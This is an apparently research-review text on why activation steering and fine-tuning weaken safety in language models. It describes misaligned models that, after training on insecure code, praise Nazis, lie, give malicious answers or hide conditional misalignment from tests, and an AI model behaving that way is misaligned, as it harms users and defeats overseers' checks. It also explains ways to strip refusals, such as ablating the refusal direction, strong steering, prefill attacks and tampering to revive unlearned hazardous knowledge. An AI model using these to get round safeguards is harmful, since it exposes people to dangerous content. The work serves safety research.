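Korznikov and colleagues checked the same explanation and rejected it. They compared the 30 most harmful SAE features with the refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.027. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of around

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} \approx 0.016$$

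in one direction or the other. The most harmful features were thus about as unrelated to refusal as random directions are.

The difference in prompts can't explain the disagreement. Korznikov and colleagues used plain harmful requests, while the largest effects in Li and colleagues' study needed adversarial prompts. But the overlap also explained 61 to 92 per cent of the variance on plain requests, so the pattern doesn't depend on adversarial prompts, although they made the effects larger.

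The steering layer is an unlikely explanation too, since both teams steered far from the model's input and output. The layer used to compute the refusal direction may matter more. A refusal direction computed at one layer can be quite different from one computed at another, and Korznikov and colleagues don't state which layer they used. If the features came from a different layer, their similarity to the refusal direction would be misleadingly low.

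The kind of vector probably matters a lot. Li and colleagues built their vectors from questions about how an assistant behaves, such as whether it flatters people or wants to survive. Safety training shapes these traits as well as refusal, so their directions could easily overlap. An SAE feature is one small component of an activation, and refusal itself depends on several such features. Most features would therefore overlap little with the refusal direction, and the overlap would vary too little to predict their effects. Korznikov and colleagues also looked only at the most harmful features, while Li and colleagues compared vectors ranging from harmful to protective. Comparing overlap with harm across all 1,000 features would be a fairer test.

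This may explain why one team found overlap and the other didn't, but not how a feature with no overlap undoes a refusal. For that, the strength of the push seems more important. Let *R* be a model's tendency to refuse, and suppose that someone adds $\alpha$ times a vector *v* to an activation *x*. For moderate pushes,

$$R(x + \alpha v) \approx R(x) + \alpha\,(g \cdot v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, v^{\top} H v$$

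where *g* is the direction in which *R* rises fastest and *H* describes how *R* curves. The middle term is the overlap explanation, with *g* in the role of the refusal direction. It changes sign when the push is reversed. The last term needs no overlap at all, and it is the same for a push and its reverse. It grows with the square of the strength, so it can be negligible for a gentle push and dominate for a strong one. Korznikov and colleagues used strong pushes, comparable in size to the activation itself.

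Reversing a steering vector tests the formula. If overlap alone explains why a vector weakens refusals, the reversed vector should strengthen them. Li and Kasneci steered three models in both directions, using vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table gives the average change in harmful compliance at the strongest setting, in percentage points, for two of the models.

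| Harmful request | Qwen2.5-14B, towards trait | Qwen2.5-14B, away from trait | Llama 3.1 8B, towards trait | Llama 3.1 8B, away from trait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | +5.2 | -0.3 | +24.4 | -0.3 |
| With refusal wording forbidden | +33.0 | -8.9 | +36.7 | +13.2 |
| With a role for the model to play | +45.5 | -15.6 | +13.8 | +19.0 |
| Reworded by an automated attack | +47.7 | -0.7 | +29.9 | +23.6 |

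Qwen behaved as the overlap explanation predicts. Where the reversed push had almost no effect, the unsteered rate was often already so low that it had little room to fall. Llama 3.1 did not fit the explanation, because pushing in either direction weakened its refusals with three of the four kinds of prompt. This effect depended strongly on how hard the model was pushed. Under the automated attack, pushing away from the traits raised Llama's compliance by 23.6 points at full strength but only 0.7 points at a third of that strength. The SAE features that Korznikov and colleagues tested came from Llama 3.1 8B, which was not one of Li and colleagues' six models.

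The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from differences in the kind of vector, the strength of the push and the model. For gentler pushes along trait vectors, overlap is a good guide to whether refusals will weaken. Strong pushes can also weaken refusals without overlap, at least in some models. The choice of model can't explain everything, because random directions weakened Qwen2.5-7B's refusals too, with 313 of 1,000 directions undoing at least five refusals.

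Korznikov and colleagues attribute the effect to complex interference inside the model, but part of it could have a fairly simple cause. The model rescales the residual-stream activation to a standard size before each layer uses it. If the added vector is as long as the activation and at right angles to it, the sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the original activation. Rescaling then shrinks the original activation, including the refusal signal, to about 71 per cent of its former size, which might be enough to turn a borderline refusal into compliance. An experimenter could test this conjecture by restoring the refusal signal to its original share of the activation after adding the vector and checking whether the refusals return.

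### Removing the refusal part of a steering vector

If steering weakens refusals because the steering vector overlaps with the refusal direction, a developer can remove that direction from the vector instead of from the model's activations. The model then keeps its refusal signal, and the steering no longer pushes directly for or against it. This takes little work because it only requires a refusal direction.

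Removing the steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction helped much less than the strong correlations would suggest. In Li and colleagues' six models, it reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only 11 to 25 per cent. In Qwen2.5-14B with one of the adversarial prompts, for example, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points. Overlap with this direction therefore predicts the damage well but causes only a small part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the vector also overlaps with other directions involved in refusal, and that later layers may recreate some of what was removed. Overlap with the single refusal direction would then be a good indicator of a broader overlap, only a fraction of which is removed by subtracting that direction.

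Xiong and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of refusals when they built the vector. They combined harmless requests paired with answers and harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the vector would favour the right response to each. In Llama 3, harmful compliance on plain requests was 5 per cent with this vector, compared with 36 per cent for ordinary helpfulness steering and 4 per cent without steering. Under the automated jailbreak, the three rates were 76, 93 and 73 per cent. It is less clear how much helpfulness survived. Llama 3 refused only 2 per cent of harmless requests without steering and 1 per cent with the safer vector, so a vector that did nothing would have scored almost as well. The result also seems at odds with Goyal and Daumé's finding that adding refusals of harmful requests to the examples made little difference.

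### Learning which part to remove

Li and Kasneci don't assume that the known refusal direction is the part to remove. They let an optimisation procedure find a direction whose removal makes the steering vector safe, and then stretch the vector back to its original length. The procedure solves

$$\min_{\hat{r}} L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \leq \varepsilon, \quad L_{\text{over-refusal}} \leq 0$$

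The direction to be learned is $\hat{r}$. $L_{\text{safety}}$ measures how much less likely typical refusal words become at the start of replies to harmful requests, compared with the unsteered model. $L_{\text{effect}}$ measures how much the repaired vector's effect differs from the original vector's on questions about the trait, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. $L_{\text{over-refusal}}$ measures how much more likely refusal words become on harmless requests. During optimisation, each constraint's weight rises while the constraint is violated and falls once it is met.

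The results below are average harmful compliance rates in per cent, across the three traits, with plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsteered | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The learned repair also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that the team had not used in the optimisation. On average, the repaired vectors kept about 88 per cent of the original effect on the trait in Qwen2.5-14B, and had a slightly stronger effect than the original vectors in the other two models. Scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions were close to those with the original vectors. Removing two, four or eight directions brought no clear further benefit.

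Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part. But the repair depends heavily on its two constraints. When the team dropped both for the corrigibility vector in Llama 3.1, over-refusal rose by 50 percentage points and the steering effect reversed. Evidently, the easiest way to make a steered model safe is to make it refuse almost everything. The repair also seems to do more than remove a harmful part, because the repaired vectors often left the Qwen models safer than they had been without steering. In Qwen2.5-7B, this happened with steering in both directions, a result that overlap with a single refusal direction can't explain.

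The repair takes more work than subtracting a known direction. It used about 1,800 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 800 to 900 questions about each trait. Each vector took 90 minutes to two hours on one data-centre processor. The result also doesn't transfer well to other traits. When the team averaged the directions learned for the three traits and removed that average from a sycophancy vector, the rise in Qwen2.5-7B's harmful compliance fell from 10.6 to 4.7 points. A direction learned for sycophancy itself brought compliance 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

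The repair also increased over-refusal compared with steering alone. The repaired models refused hardly more borderline harmless requests than the unsteered ones, but in Llama 3.1, steering towards the three traits had reduced such refusals by 2.4 to 5.6 points, and the repair undid most or all of that reduction. This hardly matters to someone who wants a more corrigible model, but it could cancel much of the benefit for a developer who is steering specifically to reduce over-refusal. Li and Kasneci did not test their method on vectors built for that purpose.

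## Why does training on insecure code change behaviour outside code?

Training can have side effects as hard to foresee as those of steering, and they last because training changes the model's parameters. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, to write insecure code. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example.

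Training on insecure code also changes a model's behaviour outside code, which suggests that it shifts more general features and not only the model's code-security direction. Several teams have tried to find these features. The wider change, called emergent misalignment, is more than a loss of refusals. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) note in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that a misaligned model can still refuse openly harmful requests while giving malicious answers to innocent questions.

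### The original experiment

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several members of the original team, describes the training data as about 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contain security flaws. The users don't ask for the flaws, and the answers don't mention them.

After training, the team asked the model open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, what it would wish for, and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold was meant to exclude gibberish.

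GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team chose the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6 per cent is therefore the better estimate of how common misaligned answers were, although most later studies use the eight questions.

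The experiment had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other, the teaching control, kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. The teaching control is more informative because it shows that the insecure code alone is not enough to cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on the intention the answers imply. An assistant seems malicious if it slips a flaw into someone's program, but not if the user asked for vulnerable code for a good reason.

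### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI's researchers looked for the change inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and used it to compare the model before and after training on bad examples. They gave both versions 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned behaviour, and calculated for each feature

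$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average strength. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most and steered the model with each of them. Ten features stood out because they could make the original GPT-4o misaligned when turned up and make the misaligned versions behave better when turned down. The team limited the strength of the steering so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.

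The feature with the strongest effect, called the toxic persona feature, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and is also strongly active on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character without rules. Turning it up made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in models trained on insecure code or bad advice. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

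A feature for villains became more active after training on insecure code, which contains no villains, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. These findings are better evidence for the feature's role than the unsurprising result that strengthening it makes a model talk like a villain. The increase in its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. On this account, training on insecure code strengthens a bad character because that makes the model more likely to give insecure answers like those in the training examples. The character's other habits then appear in conversations about money or health. The training therefore doesn't have to teach the model anything new about malice.

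Other experiments in the study fit this explanation. Training on subtly or obviously wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance caused more misalignment than training on insecure code. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers also caused misalignment. There the model receives only a score for what it writes, so it can't be copying malice from example answers. Some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

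The persona features don't fully determine what kind of misalignment appears. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful recommendations. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models after training on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways.

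### How much training restores good behaviour?

Very little further training reversed the misalignment in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues took a version that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on secure ones. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers, a single ambiguous case, counted as misaligned. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in the text and 200 in a table, though 35 steps of four make 140. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned.

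The recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of bad behaviour stayed slightly above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Benign training on another subject seems to stop the bad behaviour from spreading without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

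Dubiński and colleagues found that standard tests can miss misalignment that remains after retraining. They retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembles the training that had made it misaligned, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before any of this training.

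The cue had a far larger effect when the training data mixed good and bad examples. GPT-4o trained on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the usual questions, but 25 per cent of the time with the Python format. A model trained on such a mixture can learn to behave badly only in contexts that look like the bad examples, so a developer who tested only ordinary conversation would think the mixture had solved the problem.

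### Persona features in other models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the comparison of features in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They trained them on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. The models then gave misaligned answers to the eight questions between 17 and 35 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent after training on good advice.

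In all four models, features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation had become stronger, while features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant had become weaker. The team read descriptions of the most changed features and chose about 30 per model that seemed relevant. Steering with these features caused misalignment in about a fifth of cases. The strongest feature, for a harmful jailbreak character in Gemma 3, produced 62 per cent misaligned answers, compared with 35 per cent from training the same model. Random features from the same pool almost never caused misalignment, so steering strength alone doesn't explain the result.

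Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that strongly activates these features. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and control, and cynical or mocking opinion pieces. This supports the idea that the personas come from pretraining, but only indirectly, because the models' training data are secret and the team searched a public substitute.

Training on the villainous documents didn't produce coherent misalignment, even after the team cleaned them up and paired them with prompts. But when another language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents, training Gemma 3 on these made up to 10.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. The same procedure with random documents gave 4.0 per cent under the same training settings. The villainous content and its form therefore both matter. The team raises the possibility that assistant-style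 answers attach an existing character to the assistant's role, which web pages don't do.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identified a persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any bad training. The model read the same text twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the text was identical, the difference in activations came from the described character. Nadaf did this for four subjects, including code, and obtained a small set of directions for each. The sets overlapped by 0.51, while random sets would overlap by less than 0.001.

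When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing equally many random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona directions to the untrained model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. This is strong evidence that the directions can mediate the effect. However, the removal also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to play any reckless character. He also took the directions from a finished chat model, so they may not have formed during pretraining.

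If insecure code and malicious answers strengthen the same persona, training on either should change the parameters in similar ways. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two models that insecure code had already misaligned. For each program in the training set, it compared the parameter change that training on the program would cause with the change that training on the model's own harmful answers would cause. Insecure programs resembled the harmful answers more than secure programs did, clearly in a Mistral model (AUROC 0.865) but only weakly in a Qwen model (0.604, where 0.5 is chance).

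There is less evidence that different families of models share a direction for misalignment. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained four small models from different families on insecure code and computed the difference in each model's mean activations before and after training. Subtracting this direction within each model reduced unrequested code in answers to ordinary questions, but Syed did not measure malice. Unrequested code wouldn't count as emergent misalignment under Domingues and colleagues' definition, which requires both the question and the bad content to lie outside the training subject.

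Adding the direction to the untrained models had little or no effect, unlike adding the persona features in GPT-4o. Directions translated from one model to another often reduced the stray code too, but so did random directions. Syed's results are therefore better evidence about how to suppress a coding habit than about a shared persona.

Separately misaligned models from the same family look similar internally. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three versions of a small Qwen model, each trained on different harmful data, and ranked each version's attention heads by how much they contributed to misalignment. Three of the top five heads were in the same positions in all three versions.

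The persona explanation has the most direct experimental support. Domingues and colleagues list other explanations, which attribute the effect to the intention implied by the data or to the training process itself, and note that researchers have been unable to test them against one another because of differences in data, models and set-ups.

### Does the teaching control still hold?

Nadaf also trained Qwen2.5-14B on the original insecure code and on the teaching control, which was supposed to be harmless. Before this training, the model gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned, depending on the training run. The rate was no lower after training on the teaching control, at 4.5 to 8.0 per cent.

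The reversed order may well be due to chance. Each rate comes from 400 answers, so a true rate of 5 per cent could easily come out two points higher or lower. The uncertainty is even greater because the answers are to only eight questions. But the large contrast from the original study is clearly missing.

Part of the reason may be that insecure code has little effect on a model of this size. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the misalignment in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code in both training runs. Three more did so in one run. An effect this weak would make it hard to see a difference between insecure code and the teaching control. But size can't be the whole explanation. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025),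 the original study found some of its strongest effects in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters.

Nadaf did find a small trace of the contrast at the very start of training. He measured the model's preference for misaligned answers as

$$M = \text{average} \log p(\text{misaligned answer}) - \text{average} \log p(\text{aligned answer})$$

and calculated how the first training step would change it. Insecure code pushed *M* up more than the teaching control did in 69 per cent of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push that the two had in common. Ordinary, harmless conversation pushed *M* up too, and slightly more efficiently than insecure code. The stated purpose of the code therefore makes some difference from the first step, but a push towards misaligned answers at this stage isn't by itself a sign of bad data.

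The teaching control has a different problem in larger models, which can still give misaligned answers when the prompt mentions a class. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this control and, as in the original study, found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they presented the same questions as class material, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with this wording, so it wasn't responsible on its own. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3 per cent. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) likewise found some misalignment when models trained on the teaching control were told that the user was teaching a class on cybersecurity. It also found that these models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the teaching context.

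The original contrast now looks narrower. In GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, a legitimate reason for the insecure code keeps misalignment out of ordinary conversation, which supports the idea that implied intention matters. But in GPT-4.1 the training also linked misalignment to the teaching context, and in Nadaf's smaller model the legitimate reason gave no visible protection. The teaching control is still good evidence that context affects how far the effects of training spread, but not that a legitimate reason makes the training harmless.

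### Can steering alone produce the same effect?

Cao and colleagues tested whether they could transfer the effect of insecure-code training to a model without that training. They ran the original and the trained model on the same coding requests and subtracted the original model's average activations from the trained model's. They then added the difference to the original model's activations while it answered harmful requests on subjects other than code. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful and coherent answer in one of their two tests.

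| Model | Original | Trained on insecure code | Original, steered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Steering had a larger effect than the training that produced the vector, perhaps partly because the team amplified the vector. In Gemma and Llama, training hardly changed the rate on this test, but steering raised it. Vectors from secure-code training caused no comparable increase. This control is important because Korznikov and colleagues found that strong steering in random directions can also weaken refusals.

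Cao and colleagues call their result emergent misalignment, but they measured compliance with harmful requests, while Betley and colleagues counted malicious answers to innocent questions. The vectors from Cao and colleagues could increase compliance without making malicious answers more common, for example by pushing against the refusal direction. The experiments with persona features are better evidence that steering alone can produce the original effect, since Vetter and colleagues and Nadaf both used open questions, but neither built their directions from insecure code. Together, the three studies make it likely that a change in activations is enough to cause broad misalignment, but they don't show that insecure code always causes the same change.

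### Blocking the features during training

If the misalignment depends on a few features, a developer could stop training from strengthening them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a copy of the model on bad financial advice until it became misaligned. They then compared the two models and selected 20 SAE features that could cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the copy.

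They then trained the original model again with a penalty on those features. For features that misaligned training strengthens, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_k(x) - f_k^{\,0}(x)\big)^2$$

averaged over the tokens of the training answers. Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $f_k(x)$ is the strength of feature *k* in the model being trained, $f_k^{\,0}(x)$ is its strength in an unchanged copy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If a feature had a strength of 2 originally and training raises it to 5, the penalty is 3² = 9. If training lowers it to 1, there is no penalty. For features that misaligned training weakens, the sign is reversed.

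After ordinary training on bad financial advice, 40 per cent of answers to general prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21 per cent, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8 per cent but made 12 per cent of the answers incoherent. The features found with financial advice also worked for other kinds of training data. Averaged over six of them, a penalty of intermediate strength cut misalignment by 93 per cent, while the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the training task fell by about 4 per cent.

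These experiments trained the model to give bad answers in one subject, so it had to learn that habit without spreading it to others. BLOCK-EM achieved this much better than Nadaf's removal of persona directions, which also destroyed the narrow habit, probably because BLOCK-EM leaves the features at their original strength and only discourages further increases. Penalising random features didn't help, so the choice of features matters. BLOCK-EM also balanced safety and task performance better than four alternatives, including steering the model during training and penalising any departure from the original model's answers.

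The method's main weakness is that misalignment gradually returned with longer training, even under a strong penalty. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the layers after the penalised one fixed, so it did not depend on those layers learning to work around the penalty. The misalignment disappeared when they restored the penalised layer's original activations while the model wrote its answers. They then searched that layer again and found other features that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalising both sets of features kept the rate of misalignment lower. Misalignment had apparently returned through these other features, much as backup features can keep a model refusing when researchers suppress the usual ones.

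BLOCK-EM also requires a misaligned model to find the features, so it is best suited to problems that developers already know about. The tests used general prompts, so the results don't rule out misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains a cue from the training data.

A simpler precaution is to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that misalignment usually appeared after the models had nearly finished learning to write insecure code. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90 per cent of the task without becoming measurably misaligned. They had no access to earlier copies of GPT-4o, but using much smaller training steps removed about three quarters of its misalignment and kept 98 per cent of the task performance. They suggest combining early stopping with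 methods that act on a model's features, but did not test this.

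## What do these results show about safety training?

Many papers take the success of steering as evidence that safety training is fragile. They argue that a safety-trained model keeps the abilities it would need to answer harmful requests, that a small internal change makes it use them, and that its other abilities survive the change. If all three claims are true, safety training doesn't remove a model's dangerous abilities but only teaches it not to use them, and that restraint is easy to disable.

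### Evidence for each step

Coherent harmful answers from steered models support the first step. A steering vector contains no chemistry or instructions for fraud, so the content of the answers must come from the model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) went further. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge. The most successful method cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 70 to 26 per cent, about the level of guessing. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28 per cent, but the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66. Some internal attacks retrained the model on biology papers, but so briefly that they probably revived old knowledge instead of teaching it anew.

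The main evidence for the second step is that Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals by ablating one direction. This affects only one dimension out of thousands, but it may still be a large change, because that dimension carries much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

The third step depends on tests of general ability. Ablation barely changed most of these scores in chat models. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that in four open reasoning models, ablation typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent and undid refusals less reliably. Refusal is therefore harder to separate from other abilities in reasoning models.

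None of this shows that safety training fails against someone who can only send the model text. That would take a further argument.

### Safety training in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offered an explanation of why safety training is so easy to undo. They argued that it mainly changes the first few words of a reply, which they called shallow alignment. To test this, they took harmful answers and compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of its base model, the version before that training. At each position *k* in the answer, they measured

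$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{trained}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{trained}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

where *v* runs over all possible next tokens. The measure is zero if the two models agree. Suppose that the trained model begins a refusal with probability 0.99 and the base model with probability 0.1. If we lump all other openings together, the measure is about 2.2. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.45, it is only 0.005. In Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

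A second experiment showed how much those first words matter. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started its reply with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2 and 16 per cent, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85 per cent to between 1 and 14 per cent. A model without safety training can therefore look quite safe if its reply begins with a refusal. Conversely, safety-trained models often continued a harmful answer that someone else had begun. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found this weakness in all 50 recent models it tested.

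Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. People rarely write replies that start to help and then refuse, so the model has few to imitate. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

Later theoretical work attributes more of the problem to the mathematics of training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points out that an early token influences the predictions of all later ones, so it receives training signal from all of them, while a late token contributes little beyond its own prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a self-perpetuating effect in which late positions that barely change in the first training step barely change in later steps either.

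But other training methods produce a different pattern, so shallowness isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and measured how strongly the model suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of a reply. The average logarithm of the suppression was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with the new order. If these are natural logarithms, the typical unsafe token was about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model after ordinary training, and about 8,100 times less likely with the new order. So even ordinary training had a considerable effect well beyond the first words. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained reasoning models to work through safety questions and found a sustained change across the reasoning and the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current models as shallow, taught a model to assess the request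 before replying, and this moved most of the change to the assessment.

A model may also represent more about harm than its output shows. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers, and read the activations there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart the longer they went on, so the model was evidently accumulating evidence of harm while it kept writing. This fits the separation between recognising harm and refusing, and suggests that the link between the two is shallow, rather than the recognition itself.

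The claim that alignment is shallow is about where in a reply safety training has its effect. It is separate from the claim that refusal depends on a single direction, because a decision made at the first word could depend on dozens of directions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that the number of dimensions needed to steer refusal also varies with the context, so one direction may describe refusal well in some settings and badly in others.

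### Refusals that form during reasoning

The shallow account fits reasoning models less well, because their first words belong to the reasoning rather than the reply. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that such models tend to open their reasoning with words like "Okay" whether or not they later refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore examined where in the reasoning the choice between complying and refusing is made. For each of 1,946 requests, they generated five lines of reasoning and five answers from each. Answers that shared a line of reasoning agreed with one another much more than answers that shared only the request, so the outcome is not fully determined before the reasoning starts.

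In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome, and two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. The outcome emerged more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. The DeepSeek model was trained to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, while GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that imitation can teach a model to produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't function as it, although the two models also differ in size. Much research on reasoning models uses models trained by imitation, so it may make refusal look shallower than it is in other models.

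In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the same DeepSeek model away from refusing, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused.

| Steering | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---:|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39–43% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew while steered | 94% |
| No | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

The original reasoning clearly protected many of the refusals. But when the model wrote new reasoning under steering, it argued for answering, and that reasoning kept about half of its effect after the steering stopped. Written reasoning therefore makes a model more resistant to interference only if the interference doesn't also affect the reasoning.

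Reasoning models can also lose a refusal without any steering. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In several models with poor safety records, the estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Safer models showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, and switching these off reduced the rate of harmful compliance to below 10 per cent.

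They conclude that the models intend to refuse and then suppress the intention. However, all the refusals used to train the classifier were responses to harmful requests, while the ordinary answers came from everyday chat. The classifier may therefore detect harmful subject matter as much as an intention to refuse. If so, the model recognises the harm throughout but fails to act on it. This is a weaker claim, but it still counts against the view that such models lack safety knowledge.

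### Where in the network is the training?

If refusal depended on a small part of the network, that would help explain why it is easy to disable. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for such a part by transplanting parameters. They used two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had been safety-trained, and they copied some of its parameters into the other. They tested each pair on 90 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

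Most of the transferable refusal was in the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Copying all the MLPs restored 63 of the 90 refusals in the first pair and 42 in the second, while copying the attention parameters restored only 17 and 5. This comparison somewhat favors the MLPs because they hold several times as many parameters as attention does. Within the MLPs, the same group of middle layers had the largest effect in all six searches.

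Refusal is less localised than this suggests. Copying a short run of middle layers in full restored 21 refusals in the first pair and none in the second. Adding more trained parts sometimes made the model refuse less, so each part's effect must depend on the others. In the first pair, copying the MLPs also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests.

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found attention heads that support refusal, mostly in the lower layers. This need not conflict with the emphasis on MLPs, because transplanting shows where training stored a change, while switching off a head shows whether the finished model needs it. A head could carry information essential to refusal even if safety training never changed it.

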